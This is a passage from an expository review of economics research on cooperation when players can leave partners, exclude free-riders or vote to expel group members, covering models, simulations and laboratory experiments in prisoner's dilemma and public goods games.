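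Cooperation can survive only if starting over with a new partner is unpleasant. One way to make it unpleasant is to begin every partnership with one or more rounds of mutual defection. Economists call these rounds the *trust-building phase*, although Graser and colleagues remark that trust comes from both players staying, not from their defecting. Players who keep leaving must repeat this phase with each new partner, so they go through it much more often than players who stay.

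The condition for the threat of losing a partner shows how long the phase must be. Cooperating pays if δ(*b* − *v*) is at least 1, where *v* is what a person earns per round, on average, after starting over. Without a trust-building phase, *v* is *b* − 1, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1, which is impossible when there is any chance of separation. With one round of defection, a share δ of all rounds comes after the phase, so *v* falls to δ(*b* − 1). The condition is then

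δ*b* − δ²(*b* − 1) ≥ 1, which simplifies to *b* ≥ 1 + 1/δ.

With *T* rounds of defection, *v* is δᵀ(*b* − 1), and the same steps give

*b* ≥ (1 − δᵀ⁺¹) / (δ − δᵀ⁺¹).

This matches the theorem that Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) prove in the appendix to the working-paper version. A longer phase sustains cooperation at lower benefits but wastes more of each partnership. The table gives the figures for δ = 0.8.

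| Rounds of defection at the start | Smallest *b* that sustains cooperation | Earnings relative to full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.51 | 51% |
| 9 | 1.29 | 13% |

If nobody can leave, a victim can defect for as long as the pair lasts, which sets *v* to zero and lowers the threshold to 1/δ, or 1.25. The thresholds in the table approach 1.25 as the phase gets longer. Freedom to leave therefore hardly changes the range of benefits at which some cooperation is possible, but it can make that cooperation much less valuable. With *b* = 2, players who cannot leave can cooperate from the first round, while players who can leave must first defect for two rounds.

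Graser and colleagues describe a range of *b* in which permanent defection deters cheating but leaving does not. That range exists only if the cheat stays to be punished. If the cheat can also leave, the victim's choice of punishment makes no difference, and by the same theorem one round of trust-building is enough only if *b* is at least 1 + 1/δ.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a population can settle on a mixture in which some people cooperate at once and others defect once before cooperating. When the two kinds meet, the defector exploits the cooperator and the pair splits up. Pairs of the same kind stay together. In their numerical example, mutual cooperation yields 55, exploiting a cooperator yields 60, being exploited yields −1 and mutual defection yields 0. Each person has a 95% chance of surviving to the next round. In the stable mixture, nearly nine in ten people in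 the matching pool cooperate at once. The average payoff is about 54 per round, compared with about 50 if everyone starts with a round of defection.

The mixture works because the cautious minority makes it slightly risky to return to the pool of available partners, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good one. A few opportunists can thus replace a trust-building phase for the whole population, with a smaller loss of payoff. The example is favourable, though, since the loss from being exploited is very small compared with the gains from a lasting partnership.

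### Leaving compared with holding a grudge

Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that differ only in how they respond to a defector. The players who use them are here called leavers and grudgers. Both defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second. If the partner defects after the first round, a leaver goes back to the pool, while a grudger stays and defects until chance separates the pair. The table shows average earnings per round when each type shares a population with players who always defect and never leave, calculated from the model's payoffs with *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8.

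| Constant defectors in the population | Leavers | Defectors among leavers | Grudgers | Defectors among grudgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

When defectors are rare, grudgers punish them much harder than leavers do. A defector who meets a grudger gets a payoff of 3 once and then nothing until the pair happens to separate, whereas one who meets a leaver is soon free to exploit someone else. Grudgers and leavers both still earn more than defectors, but leavers earn only slightly more.

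Leaving becomes the better response when there are more defectors. A pair of leavers lasts five rounds on average, while a leaver paired with a defector lasts 1.8. In a population that is half leavers and half defectors, leavers therefore spend 74% of their rounds with each other, and defectors spend 26% of theirs with leavers. This assortment comes entirely from good partnerships lasting longer than bad ones. Grudgers don't get this benefit because they stay with whomever they meet, so they spend half their rounds with defectors.

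The breakups also raise the share of defectors in the pool of available partners. When defectors make up 23% of this population, they are 30% of the pool, because they keep losing their partners. A defector who returns to the pool is therefore more likely to meet another defector.

Graser and colleagues attribute the advantage to assortment, which they say holds down defectors' earnings. In this example, however, defectors earn more among leavers than among grudgers at every mixture shown, far more when defectors are rare and slightly more when they are common. Leaving helps here because cooperators stop spending rounds on partners who keep defecting. Leavers earn more than constant defectors once they make up about 5% of the population, whereas grudgers need to reach 12.5%.

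Leavers also do better in direct competition with grudgers. A grudger who stays with a defector earns nothing, while a leaver risks losing 1 to another defector for the chance of a lasting partnership. The risk is worth taking unless defectors make up more than (*b* − 1)/(*b* − δ) of the pool, a threshold of 91% here. Graser and colleagues prove that wherever grudgers do better than leavers, constant defectors do better than both, for every value of *b* and δ and every length of trust-building phase.

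### Collapse and recovery

No cooperative arrangement in this model lasts forever. In a population of leavers, nobody defects after the first round, so nobody has a reason to leave. People who would put up with defection therefore earn as much as everyone else and can become common by chance. Constant defectors can then exploit them and take over. A population of grudgers can collapse in the same way.

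If these changes happen far apart in time, leavers and grudgers are equally vulnerable. But if a defector appears while some leavers are still present, the leavers get away, and the tolerant cooperators stay with the defector, earn less and become rarer. The same effect occurs in a population of grudgers, but it is weaker. A small outbreak of defection can therefore make a population of leavers safer by removing tolerant cooperators who would have let a larger outbreak succeed.

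The option to leave also helps populations recover after cooperation has collapsed. When nobody can leave, recovery requires some defectors to become willing to return cooperation, and then someone to cooperate first, which benefits that player only if the pair is likely to stay together long enough.

Leaving gives a population another way to escape universal defection. When everyone defects, a person who leaves after each round does no worse than anyone else, so leaving can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a partner who stays can be told apart from the rest. Two people who defect, stay and then cooperate earn more with each other and lose nothing against the others. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara had already shown that such people can invade a population whose members defect and leave after every round. They have this advantage for any δ above zero. Cooperation can start this way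 even if *b* is not above 1/δ, but it will not then be stable. In simulations with δ = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection sooner when leaving was possible.

The main simulations follow populations of 100 players. More successful strategies spread, and random changes introduce new ones, about one for every 250 replacements. A strategy can be almost any rule for responding to a partner's moves, so the researchers did not have to choose the competing strategies in advance. They varied *b* from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95. Averaged over all combinations, cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave than without it, and the option did not lower cooperation in any combination.

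Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure of 42%. Stopping at *b* = 5 would have made the difference larger, and continuing to 7 somewhat smaller. The figure is also a relative increase, not a gain of 42 percentage points. The highest average cooperation rate for any combination was 78.5%. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size, since it held across the whole range and under several ways of generating new strategies.

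### What the model leaves out

The model's players have no reputations. Information about a new partner's past would make it harder to defect and then move on to someone else, and Graser and colleagues expect it to strengthen partner choice. Experiments in which players can see each other's records can test this prediction.

The model is probably too pessimistic about the first round because search is free and instant. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that in some labour-market models unemployment disciplines workers because losing a job means a spell without pay. Similarly, if everyone who separated had to sit out one round and earn nothing, someone who defected and left would earn *b* only every second round. Cooperation from the first round would then be an equilibrium once *b* reached 2/δ, which is 2.5 when δ is 0.8. But losing earnings during search also makes victims slower to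 leave.

Players in the model never make mistakes. If they did, a leaver who misread one slip as betrayal would give up a good partner and have to repeat the trust-building phase. Graser and colleagues cite a result that extremely rare errors hardly affect which strategies evolve, but that doesn't cover a household or work crew in which people misunderstand each other every week.

Everyone also plays with exactly one partner at a time, so the mathematics does not carry over directly to larger groups.

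### Cooperators and defectors side by side

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, used a simpler model without a trust-building phase. Some people always cooperate and others always defect. Everybody, including other defectors, leaves a defector after one round. Only pairs of cooperators stay together, and each of these pairs breaks up by chance with probability ρ after each round.

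The two types can coexist if ρ is below (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)². With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this limit is 0.25, so cooperative pairs must last more than four rounds on average. At ρ = 1/6, cooperators make up 82% of the stable mixture but only 54% of the pool, because defectors return to the pool after every round and most cooperators are already paired with each other.

Both types earn about 1.63 per round in this mixture. Defectors get 3 whenever they meet a cooperator, which happens 54% of the time. Cooperators get 2 in their lasting partnerships but lose 1 each time they meet a defector. If defectors become more common, the pool gets worse, which hurts them most because they depend on it in every round. If they become rarer, the pool improves and defecting earns more. The balance is stable, but cooperators disappear if they start at less than 18% of the population.

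Zhang and colleagues show that people who always cooperate or always defect, but who don't leave defectors, cannot invade the mixture. The leavers in Graser and colleagues' model could probably invade it. They would exploit cooperators exactly as the defectors do, but when two of them met, both would stay and start cooperating. People who defect only once would then replace the constant defectors, much as in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's mixed population. So it seems safer to conclude that some early defection will persist than that there will always be people who never cooperate.

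Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 264 students at Beijing Normal University, using the same values of *b*, *c* and ρ. Over the first 60 rounds, students who could leave cooperated 56% of the time. The rate was 72% among students who had to stay with a partner until chance separated them, and 32% among students who got a new partner every round.

The option to leave therefore produced less cooperation than fixed partnerships, contrary to the simulations. This may be partly because the simulations average over very long histories, in which cooperation repeatedly collapses and leaving helps it recover. Among the students with fixed partners, cooperation did not collapse and instead rose from 64% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the last ten. In the groups that could leave, it rose only from 56% to 58%.

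The students were also more patient with defectors than the model assumes. They chose to continue 92% of the time after a partner cooperated and 53% of the time after a partner defected. This helps explain why cooperation fell well short of the predicted 82%. The comparison with fixed partners needs some caution because only one group had fixed partners, while three groups could leave theirs.

### Refusing a partner without finding a replacement

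Leaving can also mean not playing at all. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) analyses a model in which players can promise to cooperate and can later decline to play. The exit option makes players much more willing to accept the commitment, but many then leave the game instead of cooperating. This kind of exit protects players from exploitation but doesn't give them a better partner.

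In *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, Hauk (1999) tested how people use such an exit. In each session, seven students in Barcelona each played separate games with the other six at the same time. A game lasted ten rounds, after which everyone received a new player number and began again, for ten games in all. Two cooperators earned 5 each and two defectors lost 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earned 7, while the cooperator lost 6.

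In one version the students had to play everyone. In another, each student could refuse any partner before each round, and a pair played only if both agreed and otherwise earned nothing. Since all players knew when the game would end, purely selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would have refused everybody throughout. Only three of the 21 students ever refused everybody for a whole game, and only one stopped playing for good.

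Hauk points out that a player who expects to meet one cooperator and five defectors has a reason to enter, because defecting against all six brings one gain of 7 and five losses of 1, a net gain of 2. A player who wants to cooperate has a better reason, because one lasting partnership can make up for the initial losses and the player can refuse the five defectors after that.

The students quickly learned to refuse defectors, and the number of defections fell from 355 in the first game to 250 in the second. Lasting cooperation was more common among pairs that kept playing than when everyone had to play. From the fourth game onwards, however, it was less common as a share of all possible pairs, so refusal had raised the rate among the remaining pairs partly by reducing their number.

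Of the 70 students across all versions, 68 at some point treated partners with identical histories differently. Many cooperated with a few strangers at first and tried others once one partnership was going well. This limits the risk without requiring everyone to defect in the first round, and it resembles the mixed population of trusting and cautious players more than a universal trust-building phase.

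In a third version, mutual defection paid 1 instead of −1, so refusing to play was worse than defecting together. Seven of the 21 students still refused to play in the first round to signal that they would not settle for mutual defection. In one session, nearly all the cooperation came about in this way.

Students still cooperated much less overall in the third version than when they had to play everyone and mutual defection had a payoff of −1. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the exit, because the payoffs changed too. Hauk calculates that cooperating first was worthwhile in the original game if the partner was more than 21% likely to reciprocate, while in the new one the likelihood had to exceed 40%. Students may also have taken more risks to avoid a sure loss than to improve on a sure gain.

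### Why one willing player did better than two

If either player can refuse to play, a single refusal ends all contact. To address this, Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, added a version with *unilateral choice*, in which a pair played if at least one of them wanted to. They compared it with the original data on compulsory play and on *mutual choice*, where both had to agree. The table shows each outcome as a share of all possible choices.

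| Rule | Cooperation | Defection | No game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory play | 36% | 64% | – |
| Unilateral choice | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Mutual choice | 25% | 20% | 54% |

Both forms of choice greatly reduced defection, mostly by replacing it with not playing. Neither clearly produced more total cooperation than compulsory play, and mutual choice may have produced less. In the games that were played, players cooperated 58% of the time under unilateral choice and between 51% and 56% under mutual choice, depending on which of the reported figures is used. When Hauk and Nagel compared whole sessions, this rate was significantly higher than under compulsory play only for unilateral choice.

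Players' earnings are less certain because the table does not show how often cooperators met defectors. The rates limit efficiency to between 17% and 33% under unilateral choice, 9% and 21% under mutual choice, and 2% and 23% under compulsory play. Unilateral choice probably left the students best off, but these figures cannot show whether mutual choice was better than compulsory play.

Under unilateral choice, players who had tried to stay out but had to play defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had chosen to play. Refusal was therefore often the choice of people who expected to defect, as well as a defence used by cooperators. Players tried to leave 68% of the time after mutual defection, about half the time after exploiting the other player or being exploited, and only 2% of the time after mutual cooperation.

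Hauk and Nagel argue that unilateral choice did better because it gave cooperators a second chance. Under mutual choice, a player whose partner had chosen to leave could no longer show willingness to cooperate, while under unilateral choice that player could insist on another round and cooperate in it. By the fifth and sixth rounds, people who were still playing cooperated about 80% of the time. Total cooperation also rose with experience under unilateral choice, from 32% in the first five games to 45% in the last five, but only from 25% to 26% under mutual choice.

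The advantage was observed in three sessions per rule, and it depends on reluctant players having little to lose. Someone forced into a game could defect and lose at most 1, compared with nothing for staying out. Players also could not pay to punish a partner, although later experiments offered both punishment and exit. Where a bad partner can do serious harm, a rule that lets one person stop another from leaving would protect exploiters as well as patient cooperators.

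## Public goods groups that select or expel their members

Splitting up a pair separates both partners, but someone who leaves a group to escape a free-rider is less protected, because the free-rider may follow them to their next group. How well leaving protects them then depends largely on whether newcomers need permission to join.

### Free movement between groups

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that communities could provide public goods efficiently if residents could move to the one that suited them best. Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, tested the idea with 90 students in Karlsruhe, divided into ten populations of nine. Each population started as three groups of three and played a public goods game for 30 rounds, with 10 tokens per player per round. From the second round on, any player could pay 5 points to join another group or start a new one,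 and nobody could keep a newcomer out. Players knew each group's size and average contribution, but not individual contributions.

Larger groups earned more in total from each contributed token, but each member received less. A token returned 0.6 points to each member of a group of three, 0.55 in a group of four and 0.33 in a group of nine. The best possible outcome was a single group of nine in which each member contributed everything and earned 30 points per round.

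Contributions averaged 5.17 tokens, or 52%, and the students earned about 17 points per round, 56% of the maximum. The average population made 41 moves, and all nine members were in the same group in only 7 of the 30 rounds. Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers. Contributions then fell, and the more generous members left for smaller groups, where the less generous eventually joined them. The more generous students moved about as often as the less generous, but earlier. Contributions also tended to fall in groups that had not grown, so newcomers can't explain the whole decline.

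Free-riders pursue contributors because they earn more in groups where others contribute. Three members who contribute everything earn 18 points each. If a free-rider joins them, they earn 16.5 each and the free-rider earns 26.5, or 21.5 in the first round after paying to move. The free-rider would earn 10 in a group where nobody contributes. Contributors who want to escape must also pay 5 points, and they may have to start a new group alone, where each token they contribute returns only 0.7 points. In 21 of the 32 newly founded groups, the founder contributed all 10 tokens anyway. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal of willingness to cooperate, but free-riders could see it too.

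Sorting benefits cooperators only as long as they meet other cooperators much more often than defectors do, and open entry keeps reducing that difference. Making movement easier does not seem to help. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, a 2014 conference paper on 40 groups, found that easier movement sped up the cycle of growth and decay without changing the level of cooperation. It recommends letting cooperators move freely at first and then restricting movement so that free-riders cannot follow them.

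Open entry can work if joining requires a sacrifice that free-riders mind more than cooperators do. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 papers, describes an experiment by Brekke and colleagues in which people chose between two kinds of group. One paid each member a bonus, and the other gave the same sum to the Red Cross. Contributions to the public good were higher and steadier in the Red Cross groups.

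The survey also covers an experiment in which Aimone and colleagues let people reduce the value of the tokens they kept for themselves, then grouped them with others who had made a similar sacrifice. If a kept token is worth 1 point and a contributed token returns 0.4 to each member, someone with 10 tokens gains 6 points by keeping them all rather than contributing them. If a kept token is worth only 0.55, the gain falls to 1.5, so a free-rider has little reason to enter such a group. The drawback of these methods, Guido and colleagues note, is that free-riders end up grouped together and never learn to cooperate.

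### Groups formed from mutual rankings

Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, let players influence who joined whom by ranking one another. Each session had 16 people in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar contributed returned 40 cents to each member of the group. After every third round, players in the regrouping treatment saw the average past contribution of each of the other 15 people and could rank those people as future partners, from 1 (most wanted) to 15 (least wanted). Ranking all 15 separately cost 95 cents.

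In *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2013), the computer used these rankings to group the four people whose ranks for one another had the lowest total. It then did the same with the remaining twelve people and again with the remaining eight, which left the last four as a group. A free-rider could not get into the best group just by ranking its members first, because their poor ranking of the free-rider raised the total.

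Two further treatments allowed peer punishment, one in fixed groups and one with regrouping. A player could pay 25 cents to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar. Each treatment had 64 participants.

| | Fixed groups | Regrouping | Punishment | Regrouping and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Average earnings per round | 12.3 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
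| Efficiency | 77% | 88% | 81% | 86% |

Page, Putterman and Unel (2002, working-paper version) report that regrouping and punishment each raised contributions significantly, but efficiency rose significantly only with regrouping, alone or combined with punishment. With punishment alone, contributions of 7.1 would have produced earnings of about 14.3 dollars if nobody had spent money on punishment. Punishment cost each player about 1.4 dollars per round, roughly two-thirds of what the higher contributions had added. Adding punishment to regrouping raised contributions further but slightly reduced earnings.

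Regrouping sorted people very effectively by how much they contributed. The first group to form contributed the most, the second group the next most, and so on down to the last. Sorting alone cannot have raised efficiency in this game, because a contributed dollar returns 1.60 to any group of four. Moving people between groups without changing their contributions changes who gets the earnings but leaves the total the same. The rise from 77% to 88% came from people contributing more, either because their new partners did or because they wanted better partners.

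Even someone who cares only about money has a reason to seek better partners. Contributing all 10 dollars costs a player 6 dollars per round, but being grouped with three full contributors instead of three free-riders is worth 12 dollars per round. Contributing therefore pays off if it gets the player into a much better group next time. No regrouping took place after round 18, so a good record had no value from then on.

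Page and colleagues compared behaviour in the middle of the game with behaviour in the last round to estimate what kinds of people were taking part. In the middle, conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate with other cooperators, may behave identically to people who imitate them to make more money. The imitators should stop contributing in the last round. The comparison suggested that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority maximised their own money. The estimate of the minority may be too high, since a conditional cooperator who expects everyone else to stop in the last round will stop as well.

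People who have seen partners stop contributing at the end of a game might defect earlier in their next group. Kamei and Putterman tested this with pairs who played four games of ten rounds each, with reputations reset before each game. They found signs that defection began earlier in later games. But when cooperation was lucrative and players could see complete records, early cooperation grew more than late defection did.

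Letting people sort themselves is not always better than having someone else sort them. In a statistical comparison across the papers they surveyed, Guido and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between groups formed by participants and groups formed by experimenters. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up together when participants chose the groups than when experimenters did. Because the surveyed experiments include open-entry designs like Ehrhart and Keser's as well as mutual choice, this average is weak evidence about any particular rule. A manager who knows everyone's record could presumably form groups as well as Page and colleagues' ranking procedure does.

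### Expulsion by vote

Regrouping leaves everyone with a place in some group of four. In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) tested a harsher remedy by letting a group that started with 16 people remove members permanently. Everyone received 10 dollars per round for 15 rounds, and each contributed dollar returned 20 cents to every member, regardless of group size.

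After each round except the last, members saw one another's contributions and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half voted to expel someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, with only 5 dollars per round. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 cents.

In games without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% in the first round to 31% in the third and 8% in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached almost 98% by round 12. In other sessions, participants played the expulsion game twice. The second time, contributions started at about 95% and were 100% in rounds 10 to 13.

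Across twelve games, groups expelled 32 people, an average of fewer than three per game. Those expelled joined a second group, which never reached the six cooperating members it needed for contributing to be profitable. Its members contributed little and typically earned about a fifth as much as those who remained in the first group.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues counted these losses in full when they measured efficiency. Even so, average earnings were higher in each of the twelve expulsion games than in any of the four games without expulsion. But if a group removes three members at the start, the most that all 16 people can earn per round drops from 512 dollars to 353, an efficiency of 69%. That is high only compared with the 31% efficiency of a group in which nobody contributes. Cinyabuguma and colleagues caution that their result depends on the payoffs they chose.

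The remaining members also gave up some earnings, since most of the people they expelled had contributed something. These people had contributed an average of 4.82 dollars per round before their expulsion, falling to 2.82 by their last round. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that the average expelled person they studied would have contributed another 14.14 dollars if allowed to stay, which would have been worth 2.83 dollars to each of the others, or eleven times the price of a vote.

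But each expulsion was followed by a rise of about 86 cents in the average contribution of the remaining members. In a group of 15, that rise increases each member's earnings by about 1.70 per round, net of the extra contribution, so an expulsion would pay for itself within two rounds if the rise lasted. Votes that fell short of a majority worked as warnings. In the first game with expulsion, each additional vote against a person who stayed raised that person's next contribution by about 3% to 4%.

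Members expelled only the lowest or second-lowest contributor. About 18% of the votes went against people who had contributed more than average, but these votes never led to an expulsion. In experiments with peer punishment, by comparison, between a fifth and a third of the punishment was aimed at the highest contributors. A resentful player can impose a fine alone, but an expulsion requires half the group to agree.

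Majority rule may not always protect high contributors from expulsion. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues with groups of six, in which voting was free and expelled members kept their endowment. Contributions were again high, at 80% to 85%, but low contributors increasingly voted against high contributors. A few such votes are a much larger share of the total in a group of six than in a group of 16.

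Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that members who contributed less cast more votes to expel below-average contributors. They suggest that people who contributed reluctantly were unwilling to let others get away with contributing less. Similarly, in their earlier experiment with regrouping and punishment, most punishment occurred in the groups with low contributions. Groups may therefore rely on discipline from members who would prefer to free-ride themselves.

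Contributions collapsed in the last round, when members could no longer be expelled. The drop was much sharper than in the groups Page and colleagues formed by ranking. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think the reliance on threats kept members from developing trust in one another. Sorting may also explain part of the difference. Ranking had already placed many unwilling contributors in low-contribution groups, where they had less room to cut back at the end. Under the threat of expulsion, most such members stayed in the main group and contributed nearly everything until it was no longer in their interest.

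### Expulsion with a way back

Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, object that permanent banishment is wasteful and that efficiency falls as groups banish more people. The number of banished people can only grow within a single game. But people who played Cinyabuguma and colleagues' game a second time expelled fewer members and earned more, so experience reduced the waste.

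Charness and Yang's experiment gave expelled members a chance to return. Nine people began in three groups of three, and each person received 25 tokens per round. After three rounds, they learned the average contribution of each member of their group and could leave. Those who stayed could then expel members by majority vote. Next, groups and individuals decided whether to merge, which required at least 60% support on each side. Any individuals left over formed new groups. This procedure took place four times in 15 rounds, after which most participants started again with new identification numbers.

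In one treatment, larger groups were more productive. If everyone contributed fully, each member earned 40 tokens per round in a group of four and 64 in a group of nine. In the other treatment, growing beyond four members did not raise the earnings per member from full contribution, so each member of a group of nine also earned 40.

Contributions were high in both treatments and slightly higher without the cap, whereas in fixed groups they declined steadily, as usual. People formed large, stable groups when there was no cap. Groups averaged about four members under the cap, and people left or expelled one another more often.

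About a third of all participants started as low contributors and later became good members, which Charness and Yang call "redemption". This was easier because groups received information about applicants from only the previous three rounds. In Page and colleagues' experiment, each person's record was the average of all their past contributions, so low contributions early on were harder to make up for.

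Redemption changed people's behavior, perhaps without changing their motives. Contributions fell sharply in the last three rounds of the second game, when no more votes were due. But at least until the end is near, an outcast who returns and contributes for strategic reasons produces as much for the group as one who has had a change of heart.

### When exclusion benefits those who exclude

How much a group gains directly from excluding a free-rider depends on what the free-rider takes from the others. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a pie, and *non-rival* if it doesn't, as with a streetlight.

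In the earlier example, where three members each contribute 20 tokens and a fourth free-rides, expelling the free-rider raises each contributor's earnings from 24 tokens to 32 if the good is rival and leaves them at 24 if it is non-rival.

The same reasoning covers people who contribute something. Suppose the other members contribute *C* in total, the person in question contributes *g*, and each token returns *k*(*n*) to every member of a group of *n*. Excluding this person pays immediately if

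*C* × *k*(*n* − 1) > (*C* + *g*) × *k*(*n*).

If the members divide a fully rival pot equally, the others earn more by excluding a member whose contribution, *g*, is below their own average. Had the fourth member contributed 10 tokens, the others would each have received 28 with that member and 32 without. If the good is non-rival, they would each have received 28 with the member and 24 without, and excluding anyone who contributes anything lowers their earnings.

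Most of the experiments fall between these extremes. The table shows what a full contributor receives in a round when one member free-rides and the rest contribute everything, and what the contributor would receive without the free-rider.

| Game | With the free-rider | Without the free-rider | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pot, 4 members | 24 | 32 | 33% |
| Non-rival good, 4 members | 24 | 24 | 0% |
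| Free movement, 4 members | 16.5 | 18 | 9% |
| Exit, expulsion and mergers, no cap, 9 members | 57.3 | 58.6 | 2% |
| Exit, expulsion and mergers, with cap, 9 members | 35.6 | 40 | 13% |
| Expulsion by vote, 16 members | 30 | 30 | 0% |

These figures help explain why Charness and Yang's groups were less stable with the cap. When size no longer made a large group more productive, its members gained far more from getting rid of a free-rider and lost nothing by splitting up.

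In *Endogenous Group Formation*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) studied groups sharing a non-rival good. Twelve people could move between groups under one of three rules. Under the first, entry and exit were free. Under the second, a majority of the group had to approve each newcomer, and under the third, a majority had to approve each departure.

Guido and colleagues report that approval of newcomers produced the highest contributions, because people rejected by a group contributed more until a group accepted them. But it also reduced average earnings, because groups stayed small and everyone outside them missed out on a good that could have served all twelve people at no extra cost. In a follow-up experiment, the good became congested as more people used it, and approval of newcomers then raised both contributions and earnings.

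Requiring approval to leave failed. High contributors were the least likely to get permission, and members who were denied it retaliated by cutting their contributions. Charness and Yang add that even under the best of the three rules, groups made only 42.5% of the possible earnings, and they consider the payoff structure highly unusual.

People have reasons besides money to avoid free-riders. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment with free movement in which some people benefited more from the public good than others. Those who benefited most kept moving away from those who contributed less, even when the good was non-rival and sharing it with them cost nothing. Congestion accounted for only about half of the movement. Cinyabuguma and colleagues' participants also paid to expel people in round 14, when only the final round remained and an expulsion could no longer deter anyone.

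### How excluders can earn more than other cooperators

Members who contribute to the public good can still avoid the burden of excluding free-riders by leaving it to others. This is second-order free-riding, which also threatens peer punishment. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) shows mathematically how a rival good can solve the problem.

In one model, people from a large population meet at random in groups of five. Cooperators contribute 1 to a pot, and defectors contribute nothing. Excluders contribute 1 and also remove every defector from the group, paying γ for each defector they remove. The pot triples, and those who remain share it equally. More successful strategies spread through imitation.

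Consider a group of five with two defectors and a removal cost of 0.1 per defector. If the other three members are all cooperators, the pot of 9 gives everyone 1.8, so each cooperator is left with 0.8 after contributing 1. If one of the three is an excluder, the defectors are removed and get nothing, and the pot is split among three people instead of five. The two cooperators are then left with 2 each and the excluder with 1.8.

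Within that group the excluder does worse than the cooperators, as second-order free-riding would suggest. But an excluder always ends up in a group without defectors, while a cooperator depends on another member to expel them. In groups with two defectors, a cooperator matches the excluder's average of 1.8 only if another member is an excluder 83% of the time. When excluders are rarer than that, they earn more on average than cooperators. When they are more common, cooperators earn more and increase in number. If a few new defectors occasionally appear, the population can settle into a lasting mixture of excluders and cooperators.

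Peer punishment has no such advantage, because a player who pays to fine a defector gets no larger share of the pot and earns less on average than a cooperator whenever defectors are present. As new defectors come and go, punishers slowly become rarer until defectors can take over.

Excluders can invade a population made up entirely of defectors. A single excluder in a group of five removes the other four, keeps its whole tripled contribution and earns 2 − 4γ, where γ is the payoff it gives up to remove each defector. Defectors in other groups earn nothing, so excluders spread if γ is less than 0.5. Sasaki and Uchida show that exclusion can still support cooperation when attempts to exclude sometimes fail, if γ is low enough.

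This invasion depends on the unusual assumption that a person's contribution triples even when they are alone, in which case they do not need a group. In Charness and Yang's experiment, someone working alone got back exactly what they put in, and in Ehrhart and Keser's, they got back 70%. With returns like these, a lone excluder would earn less than the defectors. Exclusion could then take hold only if several excluders or cooperators met in the same group, which happens more easily when some people are already cooperating.

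Exclusion also stops solving second-order free-riding if the good is non-rival, because an excluder then loses γ for each defector and gets nothing back that round, much like a punisher. Cinyabuguma and colleagues' groups expelled free-riders under these conditions, but they had 15 rounds in which the threat could raise contributions. Sasaki and Uchida's model requires neither repeated meetings nor reputations.

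Exclusion requires defectors to be easy to spot. In the experiments with regrouping or expulsion, the computer showed people's past contributions for free. If watching the others reduces excluders' payoffs, it does so even when everyone contributes, so cooperators who don't watch earn more. Full cooperation through exclusion is then no longer stable, and Sasaki and Uchida suggest that group members may have to take turns watching, as friends take turns hosting a potluck dinner.

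## Networks in which people can see records and change partners

In a network, a player can drop one partner and keep the rest without anyone's permission, whereas expelling someone from a group takes the votes of half its members. Each player interacts only with certain others, called *neighbours*, and a *tie* between two players means that they interact every round. Whether this freedom to drop partners protects cooperation depends on how fast ties can change, what players know about each other's past, what players lose when a tie is missing, and whether better partners are available.

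### Slow and fast networks

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited nearly 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and put them in networks of about 20. At the start, 20% of possible pairs were linked, so each player had about four neighbours. In every round, players chose to help either all their neighbours or none, giving up 50 points for each neighbour they helped so that the neighbour gained 100. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

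In some networks the ties never changed, and in others the computer reshuffled them at random every round. In the rest, the computer picked 10% of all pairs (slow networks) or 30% (fast networks) after each round. It showed one member of each selected pair what the other had just done, and that member could then make or break the tie without the other's consent.

Cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and slow networks. In the fast networks it stayed at around 60%, according to a later comparison of experiments in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016). The news article *The evolution of co-operation* reports that only 10–20% of players still cooperated after a dozen rounds when they could not choose their partners.

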